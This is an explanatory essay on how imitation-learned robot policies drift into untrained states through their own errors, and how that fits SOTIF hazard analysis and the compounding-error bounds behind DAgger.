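# Robots that drift into unfamiliar states through their own errors, and what this means for SOTIF hazard analysis

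## How a robot policy can leave its training data through its own actions

Imitation learning teaches a robot a task from recorded examples, called demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task, often dozens or hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. A neural network then learns to predict the command from what the robot observes, and this trained network is the robot's policy. The method is common for robot arms. A known weakness is that the policy's own small errors can bring the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where the policy may perform worse.

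In an invented example, a robot arm has learned to set a cup on a shelf. The cup stands where cups stood in the demonstrations, under the same light, with nobody near. The gripper closes a few millimetres off centre. It holds, but as the arm lifts, the cup swings and settles at a tilt. The wrist camera now shows a leaning cup, which no demonstration contained because the demonstrators gripped the cup squarely. The policy responds to this image with a lift that stops a little short. The next image is even less like the demonstrations, the next command is worse, and the cup ends up against the shelf edge. An inspection of the room beforehand would have found nothing unusual.

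A robot's grasp can be good enough to count as a success and still cause a later step to fail. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), on steering robots through language, describes placing a cup upright on a table as a task that needs a grasp that does not slip, a lift high enough to clear the table and a gentle release. The lift and the release both depend on the grasp. In a simulated can-moving task, *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) attributes failures at the placing stage mainly to imprecise earlier grasps, after which the can slips on the way. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), on flying robots that handle objects, measured transport failures after picks that had counted as successes, with an expert controller taking over the transport. When the grasp came from a reinforcement-learning policy, which learns by trial and reward, the transport still failed in 16.7% of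 episodes in one task and 30.3% in another.

Part of the problem is mechanical, since a badly held object may fall no matter who or what controls the arm. With imitation learning, the policy also may not have learned how to handle one.

### Behaviour cloning and the states it leaves out

The cup policy came from behaviour cloning, the most direct form of imitation learning: supervised learning on an expert's recorded observations and actions. Write $o$ for an observation, $a$ for the expert's action and $\pi$ for the policy. Training looks for the $\pi$ that minimises

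$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D_{\text{expert}}}\left[\ell(\pi(o),a)\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action lies from the expert's. This is an average over situations that the expert got into. At the shelf the robot works in closed-loop execution, meaning that each action changes the next observation and the policy responds to that. What counts for the cup is therefore a different average,

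$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_{\pi}}\left[\ell(\pi(o),a^*(o))\right]$$

where $D_\pi$ holds the observations that turn up when $\pi$ itself is in charge, and $a^*(o)$ is what the expert would have done there. The difference between the two collections of states is covariate shift. In many machine-learning problems such a shift comes from outside, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. Here the policy is part of the cause, because $D_\pi$ changes whenever $\pi$ does.

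Compounding error occurs when each error leads a robot to states where further errors are more likely or larger, so its deviation grows. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how one early mistake can put the robot in states the demonstrator seldom visited, where mistakes are more likely. New observations help only if the demonstrations show how to respond to them. For example, a clear image of a leaning cup is of little use to a policy trained without examples of how to handle one.

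*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes such a gap in the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks with 10,000 expert demonstrations. One of the policy's most common failures was to miss a grasp and close the gripper on air. The robot then stayed stuck, because the demonstrations contain almost no examples of a robot reopening its gripper after closing it. When a human operator failed a step during data collection, the simulator rolled back to the start of that step, so the failure was never recorded. Larchenko and colleagues added a simple rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where the training data never has it closed. Success roughly doubled in selected tasks where missed grasps were the usual problem, but they acknowledge that this was a contest entry without careful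 ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), so the factor of two is rough. They also observed that a model trained on all 50 tasks sometimes recovered by itself, for example by picking up fallen objects, while single-task models showed no recovery. A state outside the data for one task can still resemble something in the data for another.

Most current policies predict a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out the first part of it before the policy takes in a new observation. The length of that part is the execution horizon. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put the longest horizons in leading work at half a second to a second. During that time the robot moves without responding to new images, which is called open-loop execution. If the cup begins to tilt just after a chunk starts,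 the arm finishes a movement meant for an upright cup. The usual argument for chunks is that the policy makes fewer decisions per run and so has fewer chances to go wrong.

Zeng and colleagues tested that argument and found that compounding error does affect the best execution horizon, but much less than a mismatch between human demonstrators and the policy. The demonstrators act partly on memory, which a policy that receives only the last frame or two cannot copy. The researchers trained their policies on 200 or more demonstrations, and they suspect that a small training set may have inflated compounding error in an earlier study that reached a different result. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026), a small error at most of the tested states did not grow or shrink enough to give a clear result. Where the result was clear, growth was more common. Drift therefore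 looks more like a risk at particular moments of a run, probably including the grasp, than a constant one.

### Why a low error on held-out demonstrations misleads

Developers often check a policy by open-loop evaluation. They keep some demonstrations out of training, have the policy predict an action for each recorded moment, and measure how far each prediction is from what the demonstrator did. If the cup policy's command is three millimetres off at the frame where the gripper should close, the score counts only that three-millimetre error. The next frame still shows the demonstrator's cup, upright and firmly held, so the evaluation never tests how the policy would respond to the leaning cup its error would cause. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that this kind of scoring assumes the robot never leaves the states in the data.

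Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found that error on held-out demonstrations can be a misleading guide to success on a real robot arm. Four kinds of policy were trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling scored 82 trained models on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 runs on the robot. Within one kind of policy, lower error did go with more success, but no more closely than the number of training demonstrations alone would produce. Between kinds, the order was nearly reversed. At 200 demonstrations the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so models with lower error tended to succeed less often. A Diffusion Policy, which builds its actions by removing random noise step by step, had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

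Part of the inversion is an artefact, because Cowling scored each policy over its own execution horizon and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. The horizon was 24 steps for the Diffusion Policy and 100 for another type. But two policies with the same 50-step horizon had almost equal errors at 200 demonstrations, 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%.

Averaging over frames also hides problems. Cowling's held-out demonstrations total 13,372 frames, about 535 each. Ten frames of bad aim at the moment of grasping carry under 2% of the weight in a demonstration's average, but they may decide whether the run succeeds.

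The most common failure in Cowling's study differed from the one with the cup. In 96% of the runs with that Diffusion Policy, the arm never left its rest pose. Held-out demonstrations could not expose this because the demonstrator always moved. The recordings also began with idle frames, where holding still was correct. When Cowling cut those frames from the training data, success rose from 2 runs in 40 to 34 in 70. The study is therefore strong evidence that held-out scores can miss an entire kind of failure, but weaker evidence about drift. For one policy type, among runs where the arm did start, lower error correlated closely with higher success (−0.81). That figure pools models trained on 12 demonstrations with models trained on 200, so the amount of data may account for much of it. The study also covers only one task on one arm in one laboratory.

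### A changed world and a state the robot brought about

Cowling's bench was also dimmer than the room had been during the recordings. In brighter light the Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same models in dim light. The surroundings were unfamiliar before the arm had done anything. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tests such changes by introducing them while the robot is moving and comparing the outcome with what happens when the same change is present from the start of the instruction. Even when a policy completed the instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one. The change in such a test is identifiable and happens at a known time, and someone could have listed it in advance.

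The leaning cup would not be on any such list. It is a self-induced unfamiliar state, meaning one outside the training data that the policy reached through its own actions from an ordinary starting scene.

An engineer often cannot tell from a single image whether a robot reached an unfamiliar state through its policy's own errors or because something else changed. A cup might lean because it was wet, because the gripper pads had worn smooth, or because the policy aimed badly. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Physical AI* about a gripper that closes without securing a cup, which could result from a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or late execution. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. Another survey with the same short title, *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishes worn hardware, new objects and states that follow from the policy's own mistakes.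 A loose camera mount needs repair, while repeated failure on a new shape may justify more demonstrations. For states that the policy itself reached, an expert can supply the right actions in those states. Retraining after every deviation is risky because the policy may learn to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. Causes also combine. Poor light could make the first bad grasp more likely, and the policy's later actions could then take the robot further from its training data.

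### Unfamiliar states and hazards

Neither origin makes a state hazardous. A cup that leans by two degrees, for example, will probably still reach the shelf. *EqC* (2026), which builds a detector for failing runs, sorts runs by outcome because an adaptable policy may cope with a scene it has never encountered, and calling a person over is then a nuisance. Runs in ordinary set-ups, meanwhile, often fail through slipping contact, blocked views or compounding control error. Failure doesn't always mean harm either, since an arm that never picks up the cup fails its task without hurting anyone.

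A policy can also be dangerous in states that are common in its training data. Suppose every demonstrator swung the cup past the shelf edge with a centimetre to spare. A policy that copies them faithfully will do the same, perhaps with hot coffee in the cup, and no measure of unfamiliarity would detect the hazard.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance falls short. The standard for it is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Analysts who follow it look for triggering conditions, the specific conditions of a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction.

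ISO wrote the SOTIF standard for series-production road vehicles, so applying it to a robot arm is an analogy. The analogy is tempting because SOTIF covers hazards that arise without a fault, and the cup arm had no fault. Researchers already apply the standard more widely. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes generating test scenes for autonomous navigation in simulation, and its example of a triggering condition is a specific layout of the environment. An analyst who used the same approach for the cup task would list shelf height, cup shape, lighting and clutter, all of which would have been normal on the day of the run. Can an analysis that lists the conditions of a scenario find hazards that a robot creates through its own actions?

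## What ISO 21448 counts as a triggering condition

What counts as a triggering condition depends on what a scenario includes. If a scenario describes only the surroundings in which the robot starts work, the leaning cup is left out of the analysis, because those surroundings were normal. If it also covers what the robot does and what follows, an analyst can record the leaning cup. The standard's definitions are closer to this wider view than common practice is, but they don't make clear how to treat an error that makes the next error more likely.

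### From a condition to harm

A SOTIF analysis traces harm back through a chain of causes. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, illustrate the chain with a car that uses radar to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The radar's field of view is too narrow for bends, which makes no difference on a straight road. On a curved road, the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead late, so the car brakes late and hits it from behind.

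The radar's narrow field of view is a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in a system that has no fault. ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, where the developers described the wrong behaviour or left a case out, from performance insufficiencies, where the technology cannot do what the job needs, as it is here. The bend with the slower vehicle on it is the triggering condition. It activates the insufficiency, and the late braking that results is the hazardous behaviour. The hazard is the possibility of a collision, and the harm is any resulting injury. Harm does not always follow, since the driver may brake in time or the other vehicle may turn off.

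The radar is equally narrow on every trip, and the triggering condition explains why this matters only on some of them. Analysts therefore put a lot of work into finding triggers. Conrad and Schildbach give a slightly simplified definition of the term: "a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a subsequent system reaction", where the reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour. The standard's introduction also refers to "specific conditions of a scenario" and adds that these can include reasonably foreseeable misuse, but neither wording mentions the environment.

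ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 known hazardous ones, Area 3 unknown hazardous ones and Area 4 unknown ones that are not hazardous. The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. According to Hodge and colleagues, verification deals with Area 2, for example through tests that locate the boundary between failing and safe behaviour, and validation deals with Area 3, the situations that engineers have not tested.

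The cup task is hard to place in this scheme. A developer would put "upright cup, clear table, nobody near" in Area 1. Suppose the arm drops the cup in two of 1,000 runs and completes the rest. If the scenario is only the starting scene, it is harmless in 998 runs and hazardous in two. If the scenario includes the arm's movements, the two bad runs are separate scenarios that belong in Area 3 until someone observes one.

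### Are triggering conditions always part of the surroundings?

Hodge and colleagues describe a triggering condition as a set of physical properties and environmental states that exposes a gap in the system's performance. Their framework searches for such sets automatically. A language model running on a laptop writes test layouts for a simulated robot, and a second model critiques each layout so that the first can improve it. The robot then runs through the layout. Depending on the scores, the framework produces close variants of a revealing layout or tries a new kind of layout. Finally, it clusters the results to identify the gaps and their triggers.

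A search over layouts can find combinations that a person would be unlikely to list, such as an obstacle that causes trouble only when other obstacles stand in particular places. It also runs the whole system, so drift can occur during the test. But suppose the robot takes a turn badly, enters a gap at an awkward angle and scrapes a shelf. The search will tend to record the gap and the shelf as the triggering condition. The engineers might then widen the gap, although the bad turn could happen anywhere.

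Conrad and Schildbach study a trajectory planner, the part of an automated car that decides where to drive over the next few seconds. They identified 40 triggering conditions, most of them features of the road, the weather or other traffic, such as ice, oil, potholes, missing lane markings, a wrong-way driver or a wild boar on the motorway. The standard encourages this emphasis. Conrad and Schildbach reproduce the ten categories that clause 7.3.2, on planning algorithms, lists for analysts to consider. Seven concern the location, the infrastructure, the people involved or the driving scenario. The other three concern known limitations of the planner, known gaps in the specification of machine learning, and known insufficiencies together with improvements already made. An analyst could fit drift under several of these categories, but none directs attention to it.

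A few entries in the same list of 40 concern the car itself, including hard cornering, a very uneven load, a high centre of gravity and certain combinations of tyre stiffness. The planner predicts the car's motion with a simplified model that leaves out body roll, the sideways lean of a car in a bend. In a hard corner, the roll becomes large enough to make the prediction poor. Conrad and Schildbach therefore count a manoeuvre by the car as a possible trigger for an error by the planner that steers it.

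The definitions in the draft that ISO circulated in 2021 support that choice. The draft defines an action as a "single act or behaviour that is executed by any actor in a scene", and its example is the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose functions the analyst is examining) switching on its hazard lights. A scenario is a sequence of actions, events and scenes. The vehicle's own movements are therefore part of the scenario, and a condition that results from them can be a condition of that scenario.

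A note to the same definition complicates this a little by describing an actor as a person, another system or any element that interacts with "the considered function". This seems to separate the function under analysis from the vehicle that carries out its decisions. In the cup task, the arm and gripper would be actors and the policy would be the function. The crooked grasp and the leaning cup would then belong to the scenario, and the inaccurate command would belong to the system. This split is reasonable and suits the cup example, but it rests on a draft that ISO marked as subject to change. ISO did change some wording before publication, replacing "performance limitation" with "performance insufficiency".

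Misuse is further evidence that triggering conditions are not purely environmental. In one of the draft's examples, a user opens a door and blocks a sensor's view. The condition is a change in the car itself, caused by the person using it.

Researchers have also criticised the standard for the opposite bias. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces*, Okada and Gallina argue that clause 7 covers the vehicle's sensing, planning and acting, and misuse by its users, but gives no guidance on triggers that arise between the vehicle and people outside it. They attribute this to an "ego vehicle-centered perspective". In one of their cases, a video shows an automated car that stops for pedestrians, moves towards them while they are still crossing, and then steers around them. The car and the pedestrians keep changing the situation for each other. As with the leaning cup,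 the dangerous situation did not exist at the start and developed through what the car did. Okada and Gallina looked at only six incidents, most of them through news reports and videos, so their paper is better evidence of a gap in guidance than of how often the gap matters.

The claim that triggering conditions are properties of the environment therefore accurately describes how analysts usually work, but the definition is broader. There are three possible interpretations of where drift belongs in the causal chain, and they lead to different tests.

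### Drift as a weakness that ordinary scenes expose

An analyst could say that the policy has a performance insufficiency, such as imprecise grasping, and that an ordinary scene is enough to activate it. On this reading, everything that follows, including the leaning cup and the bad lift, is an effect of that insufficiency.

The overview of safety topics in ISO 21448 has a separate row for functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence and places them in scope. The draft's version of that table had no such row. The published introduction also lists unexpected behaviour due to a decision-making algorithm as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour, and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

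The trigger is harder to specify, but Conrad and Schildbach's analysis sets a precedent by including a failure with no known specific triggering condition. Their planner uses model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to find the best steering and drive commands for the next six seconds that keep the car on the road and avoid collisions. Numerical problems may sometimes stop the solver from finding an answer even though a safe one exists. Conrad and Schildbach kept this failure in their table and designed a response, in which the car switches to a backup planner, reuses a stored plan or hands over to an emergency mode.

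If the trigger is an ordinary scene, then its frequency stops being a reason to relax. The rate of hazardous behaviour from a given type of scene is

$$P(\text{scene}) \times P(\text{hazardous behaviour} \mid \text{scene})$$

Suppose one run in 1,000 involves a wet cup, and the arm drops a wet cup 10% of the time, which gives one drop in 10,000 runs. Suppose the arm also drops 0.2% of cups in ordinary scenes. Ordinary scenes make up nearly all runs, so they produce about 20 drops in 10,000. A team that listed only unusual conditions would find the wet cups but miss about 95% of the drops.

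This interpretation explains very little. The same scene leads to success 998 times and to a drop twice, so naming the scene as the trigger gives engineers no way to reproduce the failure except by repeating the task. To show with 95% confidence that the drop rate is below 0.2%, a team would need about 1,500 runs in a row without a drop. The analysis also omits intermediate states, so when a drop does occur, nobody has a reason to check whether the policy could have recovered from the leaning cup.

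### Drift as a trigger for the next error

The analyst could instead treat the leaning cup itself as a triggering condition. It is a specific condition of the scenario, it comes before a faulty reaction, and the arm movement that produced it counts as an action in the draft's sense. Hard cornering in the planner analysis is similar because the vehicle's own motion creates the condition under which its planner performs badly.

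Another entry offers a stronger parallel. The planner looks six seconds ahead and checks each plan for collisions within that time. Conrad and Schildbach point out that it may still lead the car into a situation from which no safe plan exists. The planner lacks what control engineers call recursive feasibility, which means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The possible trigger that Conrad and Schildbach name is a fast approach to a slow vehicle that the car cannot steer around. They assume that the map is accurate and that the planner knows of every vehicle nearby, so the car gets into trouble through its own sequence of allowed decisions. This is close to a self-induced state, although the slow vehicle is also part of the cause.

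When the planner's solver finds no safe plan, it returns a signal that the rest of the car can react to. A cloned policy usually lacks this advantage. Its neural network will normally output an action for a leaning cup just as it does for an upright one, without any indication that something is wrong.

Treating the unfamiliar state as a triggering condition makes it testable. ISO 21448 lists injecting potential triggering conditions among its examples of verification. For the cup task, a team could start the arm with a cup already tilted in the gripper and see whether the arm recovers. This would take a few dozen runs, and the team would not have to wait for the tilt to happen by chance.

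Such a test does not measure how often the tilt happens in use. That frequency depends on the policy, whereas rain falls on a road equally often whichever software the car runs. A retrained policy may tilt fewer cups but let more of them slip, so each new version needs a new estimate of how often the trigger occurs, even if nothing in the room has changed. Clause 13 of the standard covers activities after release, including monitoring of incidents in the field, which could supply some of that information for cars.

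The cup tilted because the robot grasped it crookedly, which was already an error, and the scene before the grasp was ordinary. Calling the tilted cup a triggering condition explains the bad lift but not the crooked grasp, which has to be explained as a weakness that an ordinary scene exposes. An analysis of drift will probably need both descriptions, a weakness for the error that starts the drift and a triggering condition for the errors that follow.

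### Drift as a loop that the chain leaves out

The causal chain may also be unable to express drift at all. It runs in one direction, from condition to insufficiency to behaviour to hazard. In drift, the behaviour also changes the condition, as it did when the robot lifted the cup badly.

In its basic form, the chain links a condition to a reaction but leaves out how long the reaction lasts, which often decides whether an error is dangerous. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its camera should detect a stopped vehicle 65 metres ahead. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in $20^2/(2\times 8) = 25$ metres, so the car can travel 40 metres, or two seconds, before a crash becomes unavoidable. At ten images a second, one missed detection uses up two metres and does no harm, but twenty in a row cause a collision. Some safety engineers therefore analyse sequences of errors and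 ask which patterns over time are hazardous.

The average error rate gives little information about such patterns. For example, two detectors might each miss the vehicle in 5% of images. If the first detector's misses are independent, the probability that it misses 20 given images in a row is $0.05^{20}$, which is effectively zero. If the second detector follows a miss with another miss 95% of the time, because whatever hid the vehicle in one image is still hiding it in the next, the probability is $0.05 \times 0.95^{19}$, or about 2%. A test that counts misses per image would give both detectors the same score.

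Analysing errors as sequences captures their persistence, but for a drifting policy the sequences have to come from runs in which the policy is in control. A detector keeps missing a vehicle because something outside the detector stays the same, perhaps the vehicle's colour or the angle of the sun, so an engineer can measure its error patterns on recordings and then work out how they would affect a braking car. A drifting policy keeps making errors because its earlier errors moved it to a worse state, so measuring its errors on recordings fails for the same reason as open-loop evaluation.

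The planner analysis shows that engineers can record a feedback loop in the standard's terms, though incompletely. The planner responds to the car's position, and a separate controller steers the car along the plan. Conrad and Schildbach warn that the two together may make the car oscillate or even become unstable. They list this as a functional insufficiency, with side wind and irregular lane markings as possible triggers. They propose keeping the first 0.2 seconds of the previous plan fixed so that the planner reacts less abruptly. The table can record the instability and the gust that triggers it, but not how the oscillation grows from one moment to the next, which engineers have to learn from control theory and simulation. Conrad and Schildbach did their analysis on paper and say that many of the triggers still need confirmation by simulation or experiment, so the entry illustrates the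 format but doesn't establish that the car would oscillate.

On balance, the chain can express drift, because the draft describes a scenario as a sequence and an analyst can apply the chain repeatedly. For example, the ordinary scene leads to a crooked grasp, the grasp produces a new scene with a tilted cup, and the tilted cup leads to a bad lift. But nothing in the chain or the list of planner categories prompts an analyst to ask what scene a slightly wrong action would produce, and an analyst who stops at the first link will find a small error and no hazard.

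### Beyond ISO 21448

A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Some of its requirements, including those on data quality and completeness, bear directly on unfamiliar states. Hodge and colleagues report that it requires developers to generate artificial edge-case scenarios to find gaps in the data and the model, and to check how far the model generalises. They add that it sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them.

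The requirement's effect on drift will depend on where developers look for edge cases. Hodge and colleagues define these as rare situations at the boundaries of the operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant to work in. The cup run began well inside those boundaries, with a normal cup in normal light. A developer who generates scenes only at the boundaries, with odd cups and dim rooms, could meet the requirement in good faith and still have no data on a normal cup held crookedly. Completeness is ambiguous in the same way, because a data set can cover every cup, shelf and lighting level in the specification and still contain no example of the states the policy reaches through its own errors.

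Both documents concern road vehicles, so they apply to a robot arm only by analogy. The analogy is close on the technical side, because ISO wrote ISO 21448 for functions whose safety depends on awareness of the situation, obtained through complex sensors and processing algorithms. A team that builds arms can borrow the causal chain, the four areas and the search for triggers, but it cannot use the standard to settle a dispute about drift. The team has to decide for itself whether the arm's own movements belong to its scenarios, and it should record that decision in its hazard analysis, because a list of triggers can look complete without those movements.

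## Counting arguments on how mistakes add up over a task

A hazard analysis that includes the arm's own movements needs an estimate of how much one small error can affect the rest of the run. The oldest theoretical work on the problem estimates this by dividing a run into steps, counting the wrong ones, and assuming that the policy rarely errs in situations the expert encountered. If it errs on one step in a thousand in those situations, the expected number of wrong steps over a 400-step task can be below 0.5 or as high as 160, depending on when the mistakes occur and whether the robot gets back on course.

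### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that compounding errors lead to a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under the policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Suppose that in the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the steps. Then

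$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the expert and the policy start from the same scene and meet the same chance events. Their runs are identical until the policy's first mistake. Until then the policy is in the expert's states, so the chance that its first mistake falls on a given step is at most its error rate in those states at that step. Adding these chances over all $T$ steps shows that the chance of any mistake in the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. A run without a mistake has the same cost as the expert's run, and a run with one has a cost of at most $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$.

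The argument assumes nothing about what happens after the first mistake, so it holds for any task, but it also allows for the worst. With $T = 400$ (40 seconds at ten commands a second) and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost depends heavily on what follows a mistake:

| After a mistake | Expected extra cost, in steps out of 400 |
|---|---|
| The robot repairs it at once | 0.4 |
| The robot needs ten steps to repair it | about 4 |
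| The robot never repairs it, and mistakes are equally likely at every step | about 70 |
| The robot never repairs it, and all mistakes fall on the first step | 160 |

The third row follows from the chance that at least one mistake has happened by step $t$, which is $1 - 0.999^t$. Summing this chance over 400 steps gives 70.5. About a third of runs contain a mistake, and those runs lose 214 steps on average.

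The last row reaches the bound exactly. A policy that errs on the first step in 40% of runs, and makes no other errors, has an average error of 0.001 per step and loses the whole run 40% of the time. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example of this kind to show that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. The case is extreme, but robot tasks resemble it when one moment decides the outcome. If nearly all of a policy's errors happen at the grasp, it can have a per-step error of 0.1% and still fail very often.

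Bagnell (2015), in the tutorial *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends treating $T$ as the length of time over which one mistake can have effects, which is not always the number of commands. If a cup always settles within 20 steps of a bad movement, a longer task adds more chances to err but does not increase the effect of each error. Action chunks reduce the number of decisions, so a 400-step run with an execution horizon of 50 contains only eight. But if a chunk counts as wrong whenever any of its steps is wrong, its error rate can be up to 50 times that of a single step, which would cancel the benefit of making fewer decisions.

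### What changes if the expert could recover

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for policies that make few mistakes in their own states, meaning the ones they reach when they are in control. The bound depends on a number $u$, which measures recoverability. Take any state the policy reaches, let it make one wrong action, and hand control to the expert for the rest of the run. The extra cost of that one action, compared with letting the expert act from the start, is at most $u$. If the policy's error in its own states is $\varepsilon$, then

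$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The proof compares runs in which the expert takes over at different times. Handing over one step later adds one more action by the policy, which differs from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$ on average and, when it does, raises the total cost by at most $u$. The proof adds up these increases over $T$ steps.

If the expert could set down and regrasp a leaning cup in 30 steps, $u$ is about 30, and the bound is 12 steps with the earlier numbers. If the cup falls off the shelf and breaks, $u$ is the rest of the task, and the bound is again close to $T^2\varepsilon$. A small $u$ means that the expert could recover, but the policy may not be able to. The policy benefits from recoverability only if its error is low in the states it reaches, and training on the expert's runs does not ensure this.

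### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to lower the error in those states. It needs an expert $\pi^*$ who can be asked for an action at any time, and a class $\Pi$ of policies that the learner can choose from, such as all settings of one neural network's weights. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$.
2. Choose any policy in $\Pi$ as $\hat\pi_1$.
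3. Repeat steps 4 to 8 for rounds $i = 1$ to $N$.
4. Form a mixed policy $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner acts otherwise.
5. Run $\pi_i$ on the task and record the states it visits.
6. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, and store the pairs of state and action as $D_i$.
7. Add $D_i$ to $D$, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
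8. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $D$.
9. After the last round, return the policy that did best in validation.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes the first round ordinary behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta_i = 0$ in every later round. For the cup task, the second round would include leaning cups because the first policy causes them, and the expert would label each one with a correcting movement. The arm still carries out the learner's action rather than the expert's, so the run continues into whatever state that action leads to.

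The guarantee rests on a result from online learning, where a learner must choose a policy in each round before finding out how that round will score it. Here the score $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the average error of $\pi$ on the states collected in round $i$. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average score, over all $N$ rounds, of the single policy in $\Pi$ that turns out best in hindsight. The learner's regret $\gamma_N$ is the gap between its own average score and that one:

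$$\gamma_N = \frac{\ell_1(\hat\pi_1) + \dots + \ell_N(\hat\pi_N)}{N} - \varepsilon_N$$

A learner has the no-regret property if this gap shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Training on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. When the expert no longer takes part in the runs, the states of round $i$ come from $\hat\pi_i$ alone, so $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is that policy's error in its own states. The average of these errors is $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$. At least one policy must be as good as the average. Putting its error into the bound with $u$ gives

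$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a term that does not grow with $T$.

In theory, this takes on the order of 400 rounds for $T = 400$ and $u = 1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the order rises to $T^2$, or 160,000. In practice, far fewer rounds were enough. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a video game, adding about 1,000 labelled images per round. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data because the expert's laps were all similar. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap.

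In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the character controlled by the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from a distance, so its data contained no examples of standing right next to an obstacle. The training data for the BEHAVIOR Challenge policy that closed its gripper on air had the same kind of gap. In both games, mistakes during training had no real-world consequences.

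### What the guarantee assumes

DAgger's guarantee requires an expert who can label any state the learner reaches. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could easily label thousands of images. A person labelling a robot arm's run has to choose the right command for a leaning cup while the arm does something else. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this as mentally demanding, since the person must give fast commands without feeling their effect. The robot also has to enter bad states before anyone can label them, and the theorem doesn't limit the harm done during those training runs. This is one reason later versions let a person take control instead.

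The guarantee is only useful if $\varepsilon_N$ is small, so the policy class must contain a policy that does well on all the collected states. Bagnell describes a drone that learned with DAgger to fly between trees nearly as well as a human pilot. Its policy reacted only to the current camera view, which was narrow. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More labels cannot fix this if the policy has no memory of the tree.

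Most modern robot policies also fail the condition on the loss, because the loss of a deep network is not strongly convex in its weights. According to Bagnell, formal results exist only for simpler learners such as linear predictors and kernel machines, although DAgger often works well beyond them. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that DAgger will help current robot policies, but does not guarantee it. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that one of the policies in the sequence is good, and it need not be the last. Finding that policy requires running the candidates, because testing them on held-out demonstrations would bring back the problem that DAgger was meant to solve.

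### When behaviour cloning is enough

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is a worst case, and behaviour cloning often works. Spencer and colleagues explain this with three regimes of covariate shift, which differ in what the policy can represent and which states the demonstrations cover.

In the easy regime, the class contains the expert's policy. Enough data then drives the error towards zero, and there is nothing left to compound. In the hard regime, the class does not contain the expert, so some error remains however much data there is, and the policy can reach states that the expert never visits. Behaviour cloning can then cost on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$, and avoiding this requires an expert who can respond to the learner's states. Spencer and colleagues call the regime in between "Goldilocks". Some error remains here too, but the expert visits every state now and then, so the policy reaches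 no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most

$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

Suppose that cups lean in 1% of the demonstrations and in 5% of the policy's runs. If no other state has a higher ratio, $C$ is 5. With $u = 10$, the bound is $400 \times 5 \times 10 \times 0.001 = 20$ steps instead of 160. If demonstrators never let a cup lean, $C$ is infinite and the bound returns to 160. A few demonstrations that contain an error and its correction can therefore lower the bound more than many flawless ones.

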